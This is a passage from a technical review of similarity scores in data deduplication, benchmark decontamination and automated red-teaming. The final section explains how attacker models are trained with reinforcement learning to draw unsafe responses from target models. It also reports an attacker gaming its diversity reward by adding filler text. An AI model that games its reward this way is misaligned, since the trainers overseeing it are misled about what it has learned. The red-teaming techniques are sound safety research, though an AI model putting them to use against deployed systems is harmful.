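| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.54% | 0.92% | 10.45% |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.49% |

Only Doc2Dial and MyFixit collapsed by Zheng and Xu's criteria. In the other four collections, the largest group would still fit into a test set of 20% of the units. Two out of six isn't an estimate of how often collapse happens, because the researchers already knew about MyFixit when they chose the collections.

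The suspected cause of the collapse was wording repeated in different documents, which linked otherwise separate groups. The two collections that collapsed did have the most links of this kind per document. But they also had the most links of any kind per unit, so the audit could not show whether the collapse came from the repeated wording or simply from the number of links.

Neither relation breaks the triangle inequality on its own, because the wording relation uses Jaccard distance, which satisfies it, and belonging to the same document is transitive. Linking units when either relation holds is like taking the smaller of two distances, which can break the inequality. But restoring the inequality wouldn't prevent the collapse. The smallest number of links between two units is a true distance within a group, and a threshold of one link reproduces the same groups.

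The threshold mattered much less than the choice of relations, at least in MyFixit. Loosening the wording relation from exact matches to a similarity of 0.5 made the largest group about four times as large, while adding the document relation at the original threshold made it about 240 times as large.

Zheng and Xu group related units so that developers can put each whole group in either the training data or the test data. Over-merging is the cautious error for this purpose, because only separating related units can leak a test item into training. But when one group contains nearly everything, the data can't be usefully divided. Over-merging has different consequences when a program deletes documents. Doc2Dial's 31,602 units formed only 18 groups when either relation counted, so a program that kept one unit from each group would delete 31,584.

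### Wrong links and missed duplicates

Better grouping can't fix a similarity score that links the wrong documents. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used embeddings to look for more duplicates in a web collection already deduplicated with MinHash. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge pairs of documents with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 1. It judged that 37.5% of the pairs at 0.99 or above were not duplicates. This false-positive rate was 34.8% for pairs between 0.98 and 0.99, and it reached 85% for pairs between 0.90 and 0.92.

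No threshold in this range would have solved the problem, since even the highest scores were often wrong. Switching from cosine to the angle would have made no difference. These results are consistent with the score measuring the wrong thing, but they depend on which pairs GPT-4o labeled as duplicates, and another judge might label some pairs differently.

The choice of embedding model also mattered. With jina-v3, more than 40% of high-scoring pairs were false positives, apparently because it gave too much weight to how documents begin. Li and colleagues chose EmbeddingGemma, whose scores best matched the judgements. They warn that the same cosine threshold can mean very different things in different models, so a developer can't safely copy a threshold from another project.

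To reduce wrong deletions, the program uses a vote instead of a single threshold. A document gets 8 points for each neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.99, 7 points for each between 0.98 and 0.99, and so on down to 2 points for each between 0.90 and 0.92. The program deletes the document only if its total exceeds 10. This change reduced the false-positive rate from 37.5% to 28.03% in the highest similarity range and from 85% to 44.37% in the lowest.

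Requiring several matches reduces errors less than one might expect. If errors were independent, two matches that are each wrong 37.5% of the time would both be wrong only 14% of the time. The remaining error rate of 28% suggests that errors tend to occur together, perhaps because the same feature of a document causes the embedding model to err each time. The vote also never removes a document with only one duplicate, because a single neighbour can give at most 8 points.

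Li and colleagues still found deduplication with embeddings worthwhile. It removed another 19.4% of the documents left after MinHash, and models trained without this stage did worse on standard tests. Many of the extra duplicates were pages built from one template, such as salary calculators for different US states. Others were copies of the same page saved at different times, with enough changes that their similarity fell below the MinHash threshold. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) had already found dense clusters of templated pages, including automatically generated advertisements for Nike shoes, in text deduplicated with MinHash.

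Whether such pages are duplicates depends on the purpose. Hundreds of thousands of copies of one template make a model more likely to memorise it, but a model trained on only one state's tax page can't learn the other states' rates. The pages differ mainly in names and numbers, and Deng and colleagues found that embedding models often fail to distinguish numbers. A developer who wants to remove the repeated template but keep the facts needs to compare the pages' templates and facts separately.

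Programs also miss duplicates when one item is part of another. For *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) asked medically trained online workers to check a public collection of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. About 21% of the images were near-duplicates. People generally agreed about which pairs matched, but existing programs performed poorly, especially when one picture showed only part of another. The researchers had used embeddings to choose which pairs people saw, so they later checked samples of pairs suggested by other methods. One of these checks found 17 more duplicates, and adding them changed the score of SelfClean, one of the programs tested, by at most 0.1%.

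## Removing test questions from training data

A leaked test question is usually a small part of a longer document, such as a web page that quotes it. A decontamination program has to detect the question regardless of the surrounding text, without deleting every document on the same subject.

Test questions left in the training data can make a safety tool look better than it is. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a model that screens prompts for attacks on other AI systems. Before training it, the developers checked the training data against Aegis-2.0, one of the tests they used to score the model. After training, they found that 21.3% of the test's prompts still overlapped with the training data, and 176 of its 1,964 prompts had substantive word-for-word matches. The model's score on Aegis-2.0 may therefore overstate how well it handles prompts it has never seen.

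### Short questions inside long documents

Suppose a test question has 50 n-grams and appears word for word in a document with 5,000. The question's containment in the document is 50/50, or 1. But the two texts share only 50 of 5,000 distinct n-grams, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.01. With a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, a program would find the question only in documents of 62 n-grams or fewer.

Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would catch this leak but cause false alarms elsewhere, because a document with 500 n-grams reaches 0.01 by sharing only six of the question's 50 n-grams. Containment detects the leak that Jaccard distance misses, even though containment breaks all three distance axioms and Jaccard distance satisfies them.

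Reflection uses both measures, on different data. In pretraining, when its model learns from web pages, code and papers, Reflection deletes any document that contains at least 30% of a test item's distinct 13-token runs. The developers measure containment from the test item's side so that unrelated text around a question can't lower the score. They chose the run length and the 30% threshold after testing how many leaks and how many harmless documents different settings would catch. For the practice tasks in later training, they use the Jaccard threshold of 0.80 and warn that a short question in a long document can score too low. The Jaccard threshold is safer when both texts are single tasks of similar length.

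A program can also cut the document into pieces about as long as the question, compare each piece with the question, and keep the best score. If the question and each piece have 50 n-grams and a new piece starts every 25, then some piece of a document that contains the question will include at least 38 of the question's n-grams. The best Jaccard similarity is then at least 38/62, or 0.61, however long the document is. But the best score does not correspond to a true distance, even though each comparison uses one. Like the overlap coefficient, it can match one document with two unrelated questions.

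### Matching runs of words

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes training data translated into 36 languages, traces the standard method to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The GPT-3 rule looks for a run of 13 words or tokens that occurs in both a training document and a test item. One shared run is enough, whatever the document's length. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching strings of 50 characters.

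Developers still use the 13-gram rule. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models for phones and similar devices, reports that the rule removed 2.3 million documents, or 0.4% of the tokens available for training. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the rule to medical papers because some medical tests take their questions from those papers' titles and abstracts. A second filter removes near-duplicates among the remaining papers, using MinHash and a Jaccard threshold of 0.8.

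Searching for short runs of shared text produces false matches. *SRPO* (2026) searched for eight-token runs and flagged three of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. All three matches were common phrases, such as "find the value of x such that". *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* at first compared runs of four characters, which occur in almost any text, and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate training examples. It then switched to runs of three words. *Tmax* (2026), which describes agents that work through a computer's command line, uses 13-token runs because longer runs give fewer accidental matches. However, this rule can't find questions shorter than 13 tokens.

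*K2-Horizon* starts from a shared run of eight tokens, extends the match one token at a time, and scores the whole overlap. Short test items have to match more closely than long ones, and a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that also copies the answer. The developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches they removed scored 0.95 or higher, so most were nearly exact copies.

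Settings that save time can also cause misses. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes Arabic-centred models, uses the same matching tool as *K2-Horizon*. The tool looks for shared runs only at regular intervals in a document. A 12-token question contains five eight-token runs, so checking every fifth position always finds one of them, but checking every tenth can skip the question entirely. The default interval of ten would have put 7.61% of the Jais developers' test entries at risk of being missed. The developers checked every third position instead, which removed the risk. Neither a true distance nor a better threshold would have helped, because the tool never examines the runs it skips.

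The strictest rule accepts only exact matches. *daVinci-Prover* (2026), which describes a model that writes computer-checked proofs, removes formatting differences from theorem statements and looks for identical ones. Matching formal statements must also have at least 20 tokens and 80 characters, because short ones, such as basic facts about numbers, can match by chance. The developers leave approximate matches for people to review.

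### Reworded and translated questions

A few well-placed changes can hide a question from these rules. A question of 62 tokens contains 50 runs of 13. Replacing the 13th token changes 13 of those runs, so the question's containment in the document falls from 1 to 37/50, or 0.74. Replacing the 26th and 39th tokens as well lowers it to 11/50, or 0.22, which is below Reflection's threshold. Replacing the 52nd token too leaves no shared run of 13, so even the rule that needs only one shared run misses the question. A search for eight-token runs would still find this version, but it would miss a full paraphrase.

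According to Xin's *What Should We Remove?* (2026), Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that paraphrased and translated test questions get past simple text matching. They proposed using a language model as a detector, and it found previously unknown overlap with test questions in several widely used training datasets.

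Developers now often acknowledge the problem without solving it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), which describes textbooks written by a language model, reports a search for shared 13-grams and warns that this search can't rule out paraphrased leaks. Such leaks matter more for model-written data because developers often produce it by rewording existing material. The *MultiSynt/MT* developers reduced one part of the risk by removing test questions from the English documents before translating them, since a text search would have been much less likely to find the questions afterward.

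### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many reworded questions the standard rules miss. They searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. They counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. They found a training program that does the same thing by a different method, with different variable names.

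For each test problem and each of five datasets, a language-model judge checked 100 of the training items in the top 0.1% by cosine similarity, either the closest 100 or a random sample. A second model rechecked the pairs the first accepted. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site. The closest training item was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so checking only the nearest neighbour would have missed most of the problems that had duplicates.

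Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and they searched only part of the data. But judging hundreds of pairs per problem can also produce many false positives. When they checked 190 pairs by hand, the first judge had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. At an error rate of 5%, a problem with 100 non-duplicates would get at least one false positive more than 99% of the time if the errors were independent. The second judge presumably removed many of these errors, and they can't explain most of the MBPP result, since about 40% of its closest matches counted as duplicates. The CodeForces figure is also less vulnerable to false positives, because the judge made fewer of them there.

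The researchers then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found. The table shows the percentage of duplicate pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-gram, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Anthropic's method for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
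| MinHash at a Jaccard threshold of 0.8, plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Embeddings designed for code, at a cosine threshold of 0.8 | Not tested | 0.20% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

MinHash and containment together removed almost nothing because both measure shared wording, even though Jaccard similarity, which MinHash estimates, corresponds to a true distance and containment doesn't. The Olmo developers had already filtered their data, so many word-for-word copies may have been gone before the search began. The result therefore doesn't show that these methods catch only a few percent of all leaks.

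At least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a test of logical reasoning, still appeared word for word in data for the last stage of Olmo 3's training. The Olmo developers have since corrected this. Even the simplest matching rule can find identical puzzles, so this leak is not evidence against any similarity measure.

### Whether reworded questions raise test scores

A semantic duplicate makes a test less trustworthy only if training on it raises the model's score more than it improves the model's general ability. To measure this, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of the questions in one half, then tested it on the original questions in both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a related benchmark, where its score should have risen too if its general reasoning had improved.

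The clearest gains came on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that the model solves by reasoning from clues. Each duplicate kept the logic of a mystery but changed the story. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the half with duplicates and by the same amount on the other half. Exact copies helped about as much. On MBPP, training on exact copies added 16.6 percentage points on the copied questions but only 2.4 on the others. Reworded solutions added 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. Rewording barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

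These experiments used far more duplicates than a model would normally see, so the researchers also tried a more realistic number. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They made four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries and put these 500 into a training set of 10,000 examples. Models trained on this set were more accurate on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates, than models trained on the same data without the duplicates. The difference was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5.

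The "realistic" duplication rate comes from much simpler programming tasks, because Olmo 3's data contained no natural duplicates of MuSR, so it may not be realistic for murder mysteries. Matching that rate for every mystery at once also made murder mysteries 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on the mysteries without duplicates between the fifth and tenth passes through the data.

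Similarity alone didn't produce the gains. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on items that had high cosine similarity to the test questions but weren't duplicates of them, its accuracy hardly changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell from 36.9% to 22.9% on ZebraLogic. This suggests that a high cosine score is a poor way to identify the items that inflate a test result. The MuSR comparison is weaker because the closest training items had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none were mysteries of the same kind, so it can't show how much of the gain came from practice with the format.

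The control benchmarks are also weak. The control for MuSR was a set of detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. The model's score on the control for MBPP, another programming test, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on reworded solutions, so the model seems to have learned something useful beyond the original benchmark.

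Leaks can also influence which data developers choose. *MobileLLM-R2* selected training data partly by how much it helped on a target set of tasks, and notes that leaked test items would bias this choice. A program that selects data this way would tend to favour reworded test questions that the 13-gram rule had missed, because they are among the most helpful items. A small share of missed duplicates could then grow as the program optimises the data.

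### How often a cosine threshold is wrong

Embedding search can find some of the questions that word matching misses, but developers then need an automatic rule for which of the similar items to delete. Some developers use only a similarity threshold. In *From Amateur to Master*, Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) had a language model write textbooks on subjects such as microeconomics, then removed any text with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

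Xin tested how reliable such thresholds are. The study covered six mathematics benchmarks and sixteen public collections of mathematics problems for training models, which contained 1,673,514 problems. Two reviewers independently labelled 594 pairs of a training problem and a test question, without seeing any similarity scores. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a further review settled the rest. Xin set aside 146 pairs from collections and test questions that were not used to choose a threshold.

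The table shows the results on those 146 pairs, weighted to reflect how Xin sampled them. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that were real leaks, and recall is the share of real leaks that the rule flagged. The word-overlap rule flags a pair if the training problem matches the test question exactly, contains at least half of its 13-grams, or has an estimated Jaccard similarity to it of at least 0.7. Each cosine rule flags everything the word-overlap rule does, plus any pair whose cosine similarity is at or above the threshold.

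| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or nearly exact match | 100% | 7% |
| Word overlap | 70% | 30% |
| Word overlap or cosine of at least 0.98 | 70% | 30% |
| Word overlap or cosine of at least 0.95 | 82% | 63% |
| Word overlap or cosine of at least 0.90 | 67% | 88% |
| Word overlap or cosine of at least 0.85 | 28% | 97% |
| Word overlap or cosine of at least 0.80 | 16% | 99% |
| Decisions by a language-model judge, with fixed rules for other pairs | 98% | 98% |

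No threshold reached 90% on both precision and recall, and dropping the word-overlap matches wouldn't fix this. Xin's weighted counts imply about 426 real leaks, and the rule with a threshold of 0.90 found 88% of them. A rule based on cosine alone would need a lower threshold to find 90%. Any such threshold, including those Xin didn't try, would also flag at least 132 harmless pairs that score 0.90 or higher, so precision couldn't exceed 426/558, or 76%.

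A threshold that works on one collection can also fail on another. On the 448 pairs set aside for choosing a threshold, 0.90 had a precision of 22%, compared with 67% on the other pairs. Xin had decided in advance to pick the lowest threshold with a precision of at least 90%, counting uncertain cases as errors, but no threshold met that requirement.

A training problem that is wrongly matched to one test question might still leak another, so Xin reviewed every match the search had found for each of 80 training problems. At a threshold of 0.80, the program would have deleted 59 of them, and 52 of those deletions would have been wrong. The share of wrong deletions fell to 19 of 25 at 0.85, 3 of 7 at 0.90 and 1 of 5 at 0.95. Many of the wrongly deleted problems came from familiar templates, with the same scenario but different numbers.

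Even the loosest threshold would delete only 16,067 of the 1.67 million problems, or 0.96%. A developer with plenty of data might accept that loss to catch more leaks. But the deleted problems are the ones most similar to the test questions, and Xin didn't train any models to find out whether losing them matters.

### Asking a judge to decide

The rule with the best results in Xin's study uses similarity scores to find candidates and a language model to check many of them. It removes any problem that matches a test question exactly, or that the model classifies as the same as a test question or as including one. For pairs that the model hasn't checked, the rule uses strict fixed criteria, such as a cosine of at least 0.95 and the same final answer. It would have deleted 1,314 problems from the full collections, less than a twelfth as many as the cosine threshold of 0.80.

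Xin could measure the 98% recall only among pairs that the initial search had found, and this search required either some word overlap or a cosine of at least 0.80. Leaks that met neither condition don't count as misses. The threshold of 0.80 also appears to find 99% of leaks because it flags almost every pair that the search returned.

There is even less evidence about wrong deletions. The judge-based rule would have deleted only six of the 80 problems that Xin reviewed in full. None of these deletions was clearly wrong, but one remained uncertain. Even if 39% of such deletions were wrong, a sample of six would contain no errors about one time in twenty. When Xin counted uncertain pairs as errors, the rule's precision was 94% on the held-out data but 81% on the pairs used to choose a threshold. The study covers only mathematics problems in English and used the same two reviewers throughout.

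NVIDIA tested a similar process on a much larger set of artificial leaks (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). The developers altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways, including adding typos, cutting text, paraphrasing and translating. They mixed the results with questions from other benchmarks on similar subjects. The program compares runs of eight and 13 words, as well as embeddings of short pieces of each text. A judge then examines the most promising candidates.

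At thresholds strict enough to avoid all false alarms, word matching alone found about a quarter of the altered questions and embeddings alone found about half. The judge found 87.5% for one benchmark and 79.1% for the other, with one false alarm among 12,763 unrelated questions. The questions it missed were mostly ones that the developers had heavily cut or made very general, and some of these no longer identified the original. The false-alarm rate may understate the problem, because the unrelated questions came from other benchmarks and probably included few that shared a test question's template but used different numbers. Such questions caused many of the errors in Xin's study.

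NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples, or about 0.09%, from its real training data. The judge classified only about 3% of the candidate pairs as serious leaks, so if the program had treated every candidate as a leak, it would usually have been wrong by the judge's standard.

Similarity scores can overstate real overlap even more in a specialised field. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, searched general-purpose training data for questions from CyberMetric-500, a cybersecurity test. Embedding similarity flagged 33.2% of the test's 500 questions as present in the Alpaca dataset, but a judge confirmed only 2.2%. For the Tülu 3 dataset, the figures were 28% and 0.6%. The researchers suspect that the embeddings scored texts as similar because they shared technical vocabulary, even when their content differed.

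Judges also make mistakes. Weerawardhena and colleagues searched a dataset that its developers had built from another cybersecurity benchmark. For one part of that benchmark, exact matching found 83.1% of the questions, but embedding search followed by a judge confirmed only 74.9%. Exact copies have the highest possible cosine similarity, so the search should have found them, and the judge probably rejected some genuine leaks. A program can avoid this by deleting exact matches and sending only the other candidates to a judge, as in Xin's study.

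### Testing the three explanations

Replacing cosine with the angle would not change any decision made by the cosine rules in Xin's study. A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of about 36.9 degrees, so using that angle as the threshold would delete the same 59 problems and make the same 52 mistakes. The same is true of the other thresholds, so cosine's failure to satisfy the distance axioms didn't cause these errors.

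The length problem supports the second view, that good similarity scores needn't be true distances. Containment finds a short question in a long document because it ignores the rest of the document, which is also why it breaks the axioms. The second view is also that failures come from how people use the scores, but Xin's results show that this is only partly true. A threshold of 0.80 is clearly a bad choice, but no other threshold would have given both high precision and high recall.

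The results fit best with the third view, that the scores measure the wrong thing. Word overlap misses reworded questions, and cosine similarity often fails to distinguish the same problem from another on the same subject. Adding a judge to the same search improved both precision and recall, which moving the threshold couldn't do. Xin's study also meets most of the conditions for testing this view, since people applied predefined labels without seeing the scores. But it didn't compare leaks and harmless pairs with equal word overlap, so it can't show exactly which feature of the texts caused the embeddings' errors.

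A judge still needs a definition of a leak, and the three main studies use different ones. Suppose a test question is to find the speed of a train that travels 90 miles in three hours, and a training problem is the same except that the train travels 80 miles in two hours. Xin's reviewers would label the training problem a changed version and keep it. NVIDIA's judge can label it "method leakage", and the program deletes it if the judge rates the unfair advantage at 3 or more out of 4. Spiesberger and colleagues would ask whether learning to solve the training problem is enough to solve the test question, which depends on how easily a model can replace the numbers. A program could therefore find 98% of leaks by one definition and miss many by another.

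## Diversity rewards for automated red-teaming

In automated red-teaming, the similarity score is part of the attacking model's training reward, so the model can learn to exploit the score's errors. This is less likely in decontamination, where most of the texts being compared come from writers who knew nothing about the program's score.

### Why attackers repeat themselves

If the reward depends only on success, training does not encourage the attacker to find a second attack once one works. For example, in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the attacker writes a group of attacks with the same goal, and each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attack more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

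Suppose four attacks in a group of 16 succeed. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Near-identical successes each get the full 1.73. If three of the four use the same tactic, that tactic gets three times as much reinforcement as the tactic used in the fourth. It then appears more often in the next group, where it gains more reinforcement.

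Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in three training runs with GRPO. The attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful goals, and Tava calculated the average cosine distance between attacks with the same goal. By the end of training, this distance had fallen by 37% to 39%, while the share of goals for which the first attack succeeded had risen from almost zero to between 58% and 85%. Near-duplicates, meaning attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to another attack with the same goal, rose from at most 4.5% of attacks to between 13% and 21%. One family of tactics grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% late in training.

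Some of the measured decline comes from attacks getting longer. In two of the runs, the attacks roughly doubled in length, and Tava's embedding model gave longer attacks higher similarity scores even before training. (Liu and Shu found the same effect in Reddit comments with a model from the same family, BGE.) Comparing only attacks of similar length reduces the decline to between 28% and 32%. All three runs also used the same 26 goals, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

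In these runs, a second model learned to defend itself as the attacker improved. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updating the defender only delays the attacker's loss of diversity, and that attackers with and without a changing defender have similar diversity by the 24th iteration.

### The reward in curiosity-driven red-teaming

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* offered an influential remedy in 2024, which was to pay the attacker for novelty as well as success. If x is the attack and y is the target model's response, the reward is

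R(y) − β · KL − λ₁ · log π(x) + λ₂ · B_words(x) + λ₃ · B_embedding(x)

R(y) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the response is toxic. KL measures how far the attacker has drifted from the language model it started as, and subtracting it discourages unnatural text. π(x) is the probability the attacker assigns to its own attack, so −log π(x) is an entropy bonus that rewards unlikely outputs and keeps the attacker's behaviour random.

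The last two terms compare the attack with earlier ones. B_words is minus the attack's SelfBLEU score, its BLEU score with all earlier attacks as references. BLEU's asymmetry does no harm here because the reward always compares new attacks with old ones. B_embedding is minus the average cosine similarity between the new attack's embedding and those of earlier attacks. (The published formula shows a sum, but the researchers treat the term as lying between 0 and 1, which fits an average.) Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 for the entropy bonus and 0.001 for the KL penalty. For attacks phrased as instructions, the researchers added a penalty for gibberish.

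The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the variety of the embeddings but left the variety of n-grams unchanged. An attacker can behave randomly and still keep repeating the same few attacks, because the bonus does not depend on which attacks it has already tried. Adding both novelty terms gave the greatest variety, with about the same success rate. But the researchers measured variety by SelfBLEU and embedding distance, the same kinds of score they had rewarded, so an attacker that had learned to raise those scores without changing tactics would also have done well.

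The success score was also flawed. The method found 196 prompts that drew apparently toxic responses from a version of Llama 2 that had scored 0% for toxicity on a standard test. In one published example, the model responded that becoming a doctor wasn't realistic for the user because the user was a language model. The classifier gave this odd but harmless reply a 94% probability of being toxic, so at least some of the 196 prompts exposed weaknesses in the classifier rather than in the target model.

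### Averaging over all past attacks

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies a fault in the embedding term, which averages over past attacks. As the history grows, each new attack changes the average less, so the attacker can repeat an unusual attack with almost no penalty.

Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts whose embeddings all point in one direction, then finds an unrelated prompt whose embedding is at right angles to theirs. The new prompt's average similarity to the history is 0. After ten copies of it are added to the history, the next copy has a similarity of 1 to those ten and 0 to the other 1,000, so its average is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. A copy's similarity to its nearest neighbour is 1 once the history contains one earlier copy.

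The average can even rank the copy above a new prompt. The table compares three candidates for the next attack. The new prompt has a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the original 1,000 and is unrelated to the repeated prompt.

| Next attack | Average over all past attacks | Average over the 16 nearest | Nearest only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another of the original 1,000 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Eleventh copy of the unrelated prompt | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 |
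| A new prompt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A reward for low average similarity ranks the eleventh copy as the most novel of the three because, for embeddings of length 1, the average similarity equals the inner product of the new embedding with the mean of all past ones. The reward therefore depends on the history only through that mean. It encourages the attacker to move away from the centre of its past attacks, but doesn't indicate whether the attacker has already explored the region it is moving to.

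Zhao and colleagues proved that, with t attacks in the history, an exact repeat of the latest one can lower the embedding reward by at most 2/(t + 1), which is about 0.002 after 1,000 attacks. They replaced the average over all past attacks with the average over the k nearest, with k = 16. The reward for repeating an attack then falls to its minimum within k repeats, however long the history is.

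Despite the fault, the n-gram term penalises exact copies heavily because it compares each attack with its closest matches, so the attacker has to reword the attack each time. Plots of the embeddings fit this account, since the older method's attacks spread mostly in one direction while those of DiveR-CT covered the space more evenly.

### How much the nearest-neighbour repair helps

DiveR-CT also treats every attack above a chosen threshold as good enough, rather than rewarding more toxic responses more highly. This leaves the attacker freer to pursue variety. To separate the effects of the two changes, Zhao and colleagues tested several combinations, using a small model based on GPT-2 as both attacker and target. The table gives averages over three runs, and higher numbers in the last three columns mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a set contains,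 apparently expressed here as a share of the sample.

| Method | Embedding reward compares with | Success rate | N-gram variety | Average cosine distance | Vendi score (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT | All past attacks | 69% | 0.792 | 0.411 | 0.117 |
| DiveR-CT | 16 nearest | 69% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| DiveR-CT | Nearest only | 68% | 0.837 | 0.388 | 0.113 |
| Curiosity-driven | All past attacks | 44% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
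| Curiosity-driven | 16 nearest | 48% | 0.834 | 0.387 | 0.102 |

The repair alone raised DiveR-CT's Vendi score only from 0.117 to 0.123, which is within the variation between runs. It helped the older method more, but DiveR-CT still did better at a similar success rate, so much of its advantage came from the change in how success counts.

The full average scored higher on one measure, average cosine distance, because that is what it rewards. This measure has the same weakness as the reward, since a few widely separated clusters can score well on it. A developer who compared the two versions by this measure would have concluded that the repair made the attacks less diverse.

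Some later systems still use the average. *TriPlay-RL* converts the average similarity s to all earlier successful attacks into a penalty of e^(ks) − 1, where k = ln(11/6). The penalty is 0.83 when s is 1, but for the unrelated prompt repeated ten times, it would be about 0.006 before weighting. The curve is meant to penalize high similarity more severely, but it can't do so when averaging has already lowered s.

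A diversity reward based on average similarity can still be better than none. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model rewarded for low average cosine similarity to a set of reference attacks. Its attacks became more varied by that measure and succeeded more often on kinds of goals it hadn't been trained on, though slightly less often on familiar ones. With some settings, adding the reward made training collapse, and the developers couldn't explain why.

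### Two clusters that outscore ten different answers

Averaging causes a related problem when the reward compares the members of a group with each other. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five with embeddings that point in one direction and five with embeddings that point in the opposite direction. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are opposites with a cosine distance of 2, and 20 are identical with a distance of 0, so the average is 50/45, or 1.11. Ten answers whose embeddings are at right angles to each other have an average distance of only 1, so they score lower than two answers repeated five times each.

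Real embeddings are rarely exact opposites, but the same tendency appears in practice. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained a model to recommend a city to visit. The model kept recommending the same city when it had no diversity reward, and two cities dominated its answers when it was rewarded for average pairwise distance.

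Their alternative uses the determinant of a matrix, a square table that holds the inner products of all pairs of embeddings. This determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. A group of near-identical answers spans almost no volume, however far it lies from other groups. Because values near zero destabilise training, the researchers add 1 to each diagonal entry before computing the determinant. The result is 1,024 for the ten answers at right angles and only 11 for the two opposite clusters. In the city experiment, this reward produced the most varied recommendations.

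### Filler text and uniform-looking attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They first had a language model generate many different goals, then trained an attacker to write several attacks in a row for each goal. Each attack after the first earned a diversity reward of 1 minus its cosine similarity to the most similar earlier attack in the series.

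The attacker could easily raise this reward by adding arbitrary text to its attacks. Beutel and colleagues responded with a length penalty that can cut the total reward roughly in half. They also wanted shorter attacks because ordinary users are more likely to find them by accident. The reward was already based on the most similar past attack instead of an average, so averaging can't explain this fault.

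The table shows results from their test on eliciting unsafe responses. Diversity is based on the average cosine similarity between attacks, and a higher diversity score means more varied attacks. Style diversity is the same measure after a calculation that removes the attack's goal. Success means OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the response.

| Method | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
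|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Specific goals, one attack at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Specific goals, series of attacks, reward for any difference | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Specific goals, series of attacks, reward for different style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

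The curiosity-driven attacker scored four times as high on diversity as the one trained only for success, but Beutel and colleagues read its attacks and found them "fairly uniform to the human eye". They judged the examples informally, without independent raters, and the method was a competitor to their own. Their version of it compared each attack only with those from the last ten batches, so it could return to older attacks without penalty. Its success rate of 69% varied widely between runs, with an error margin of 42 percentage points.

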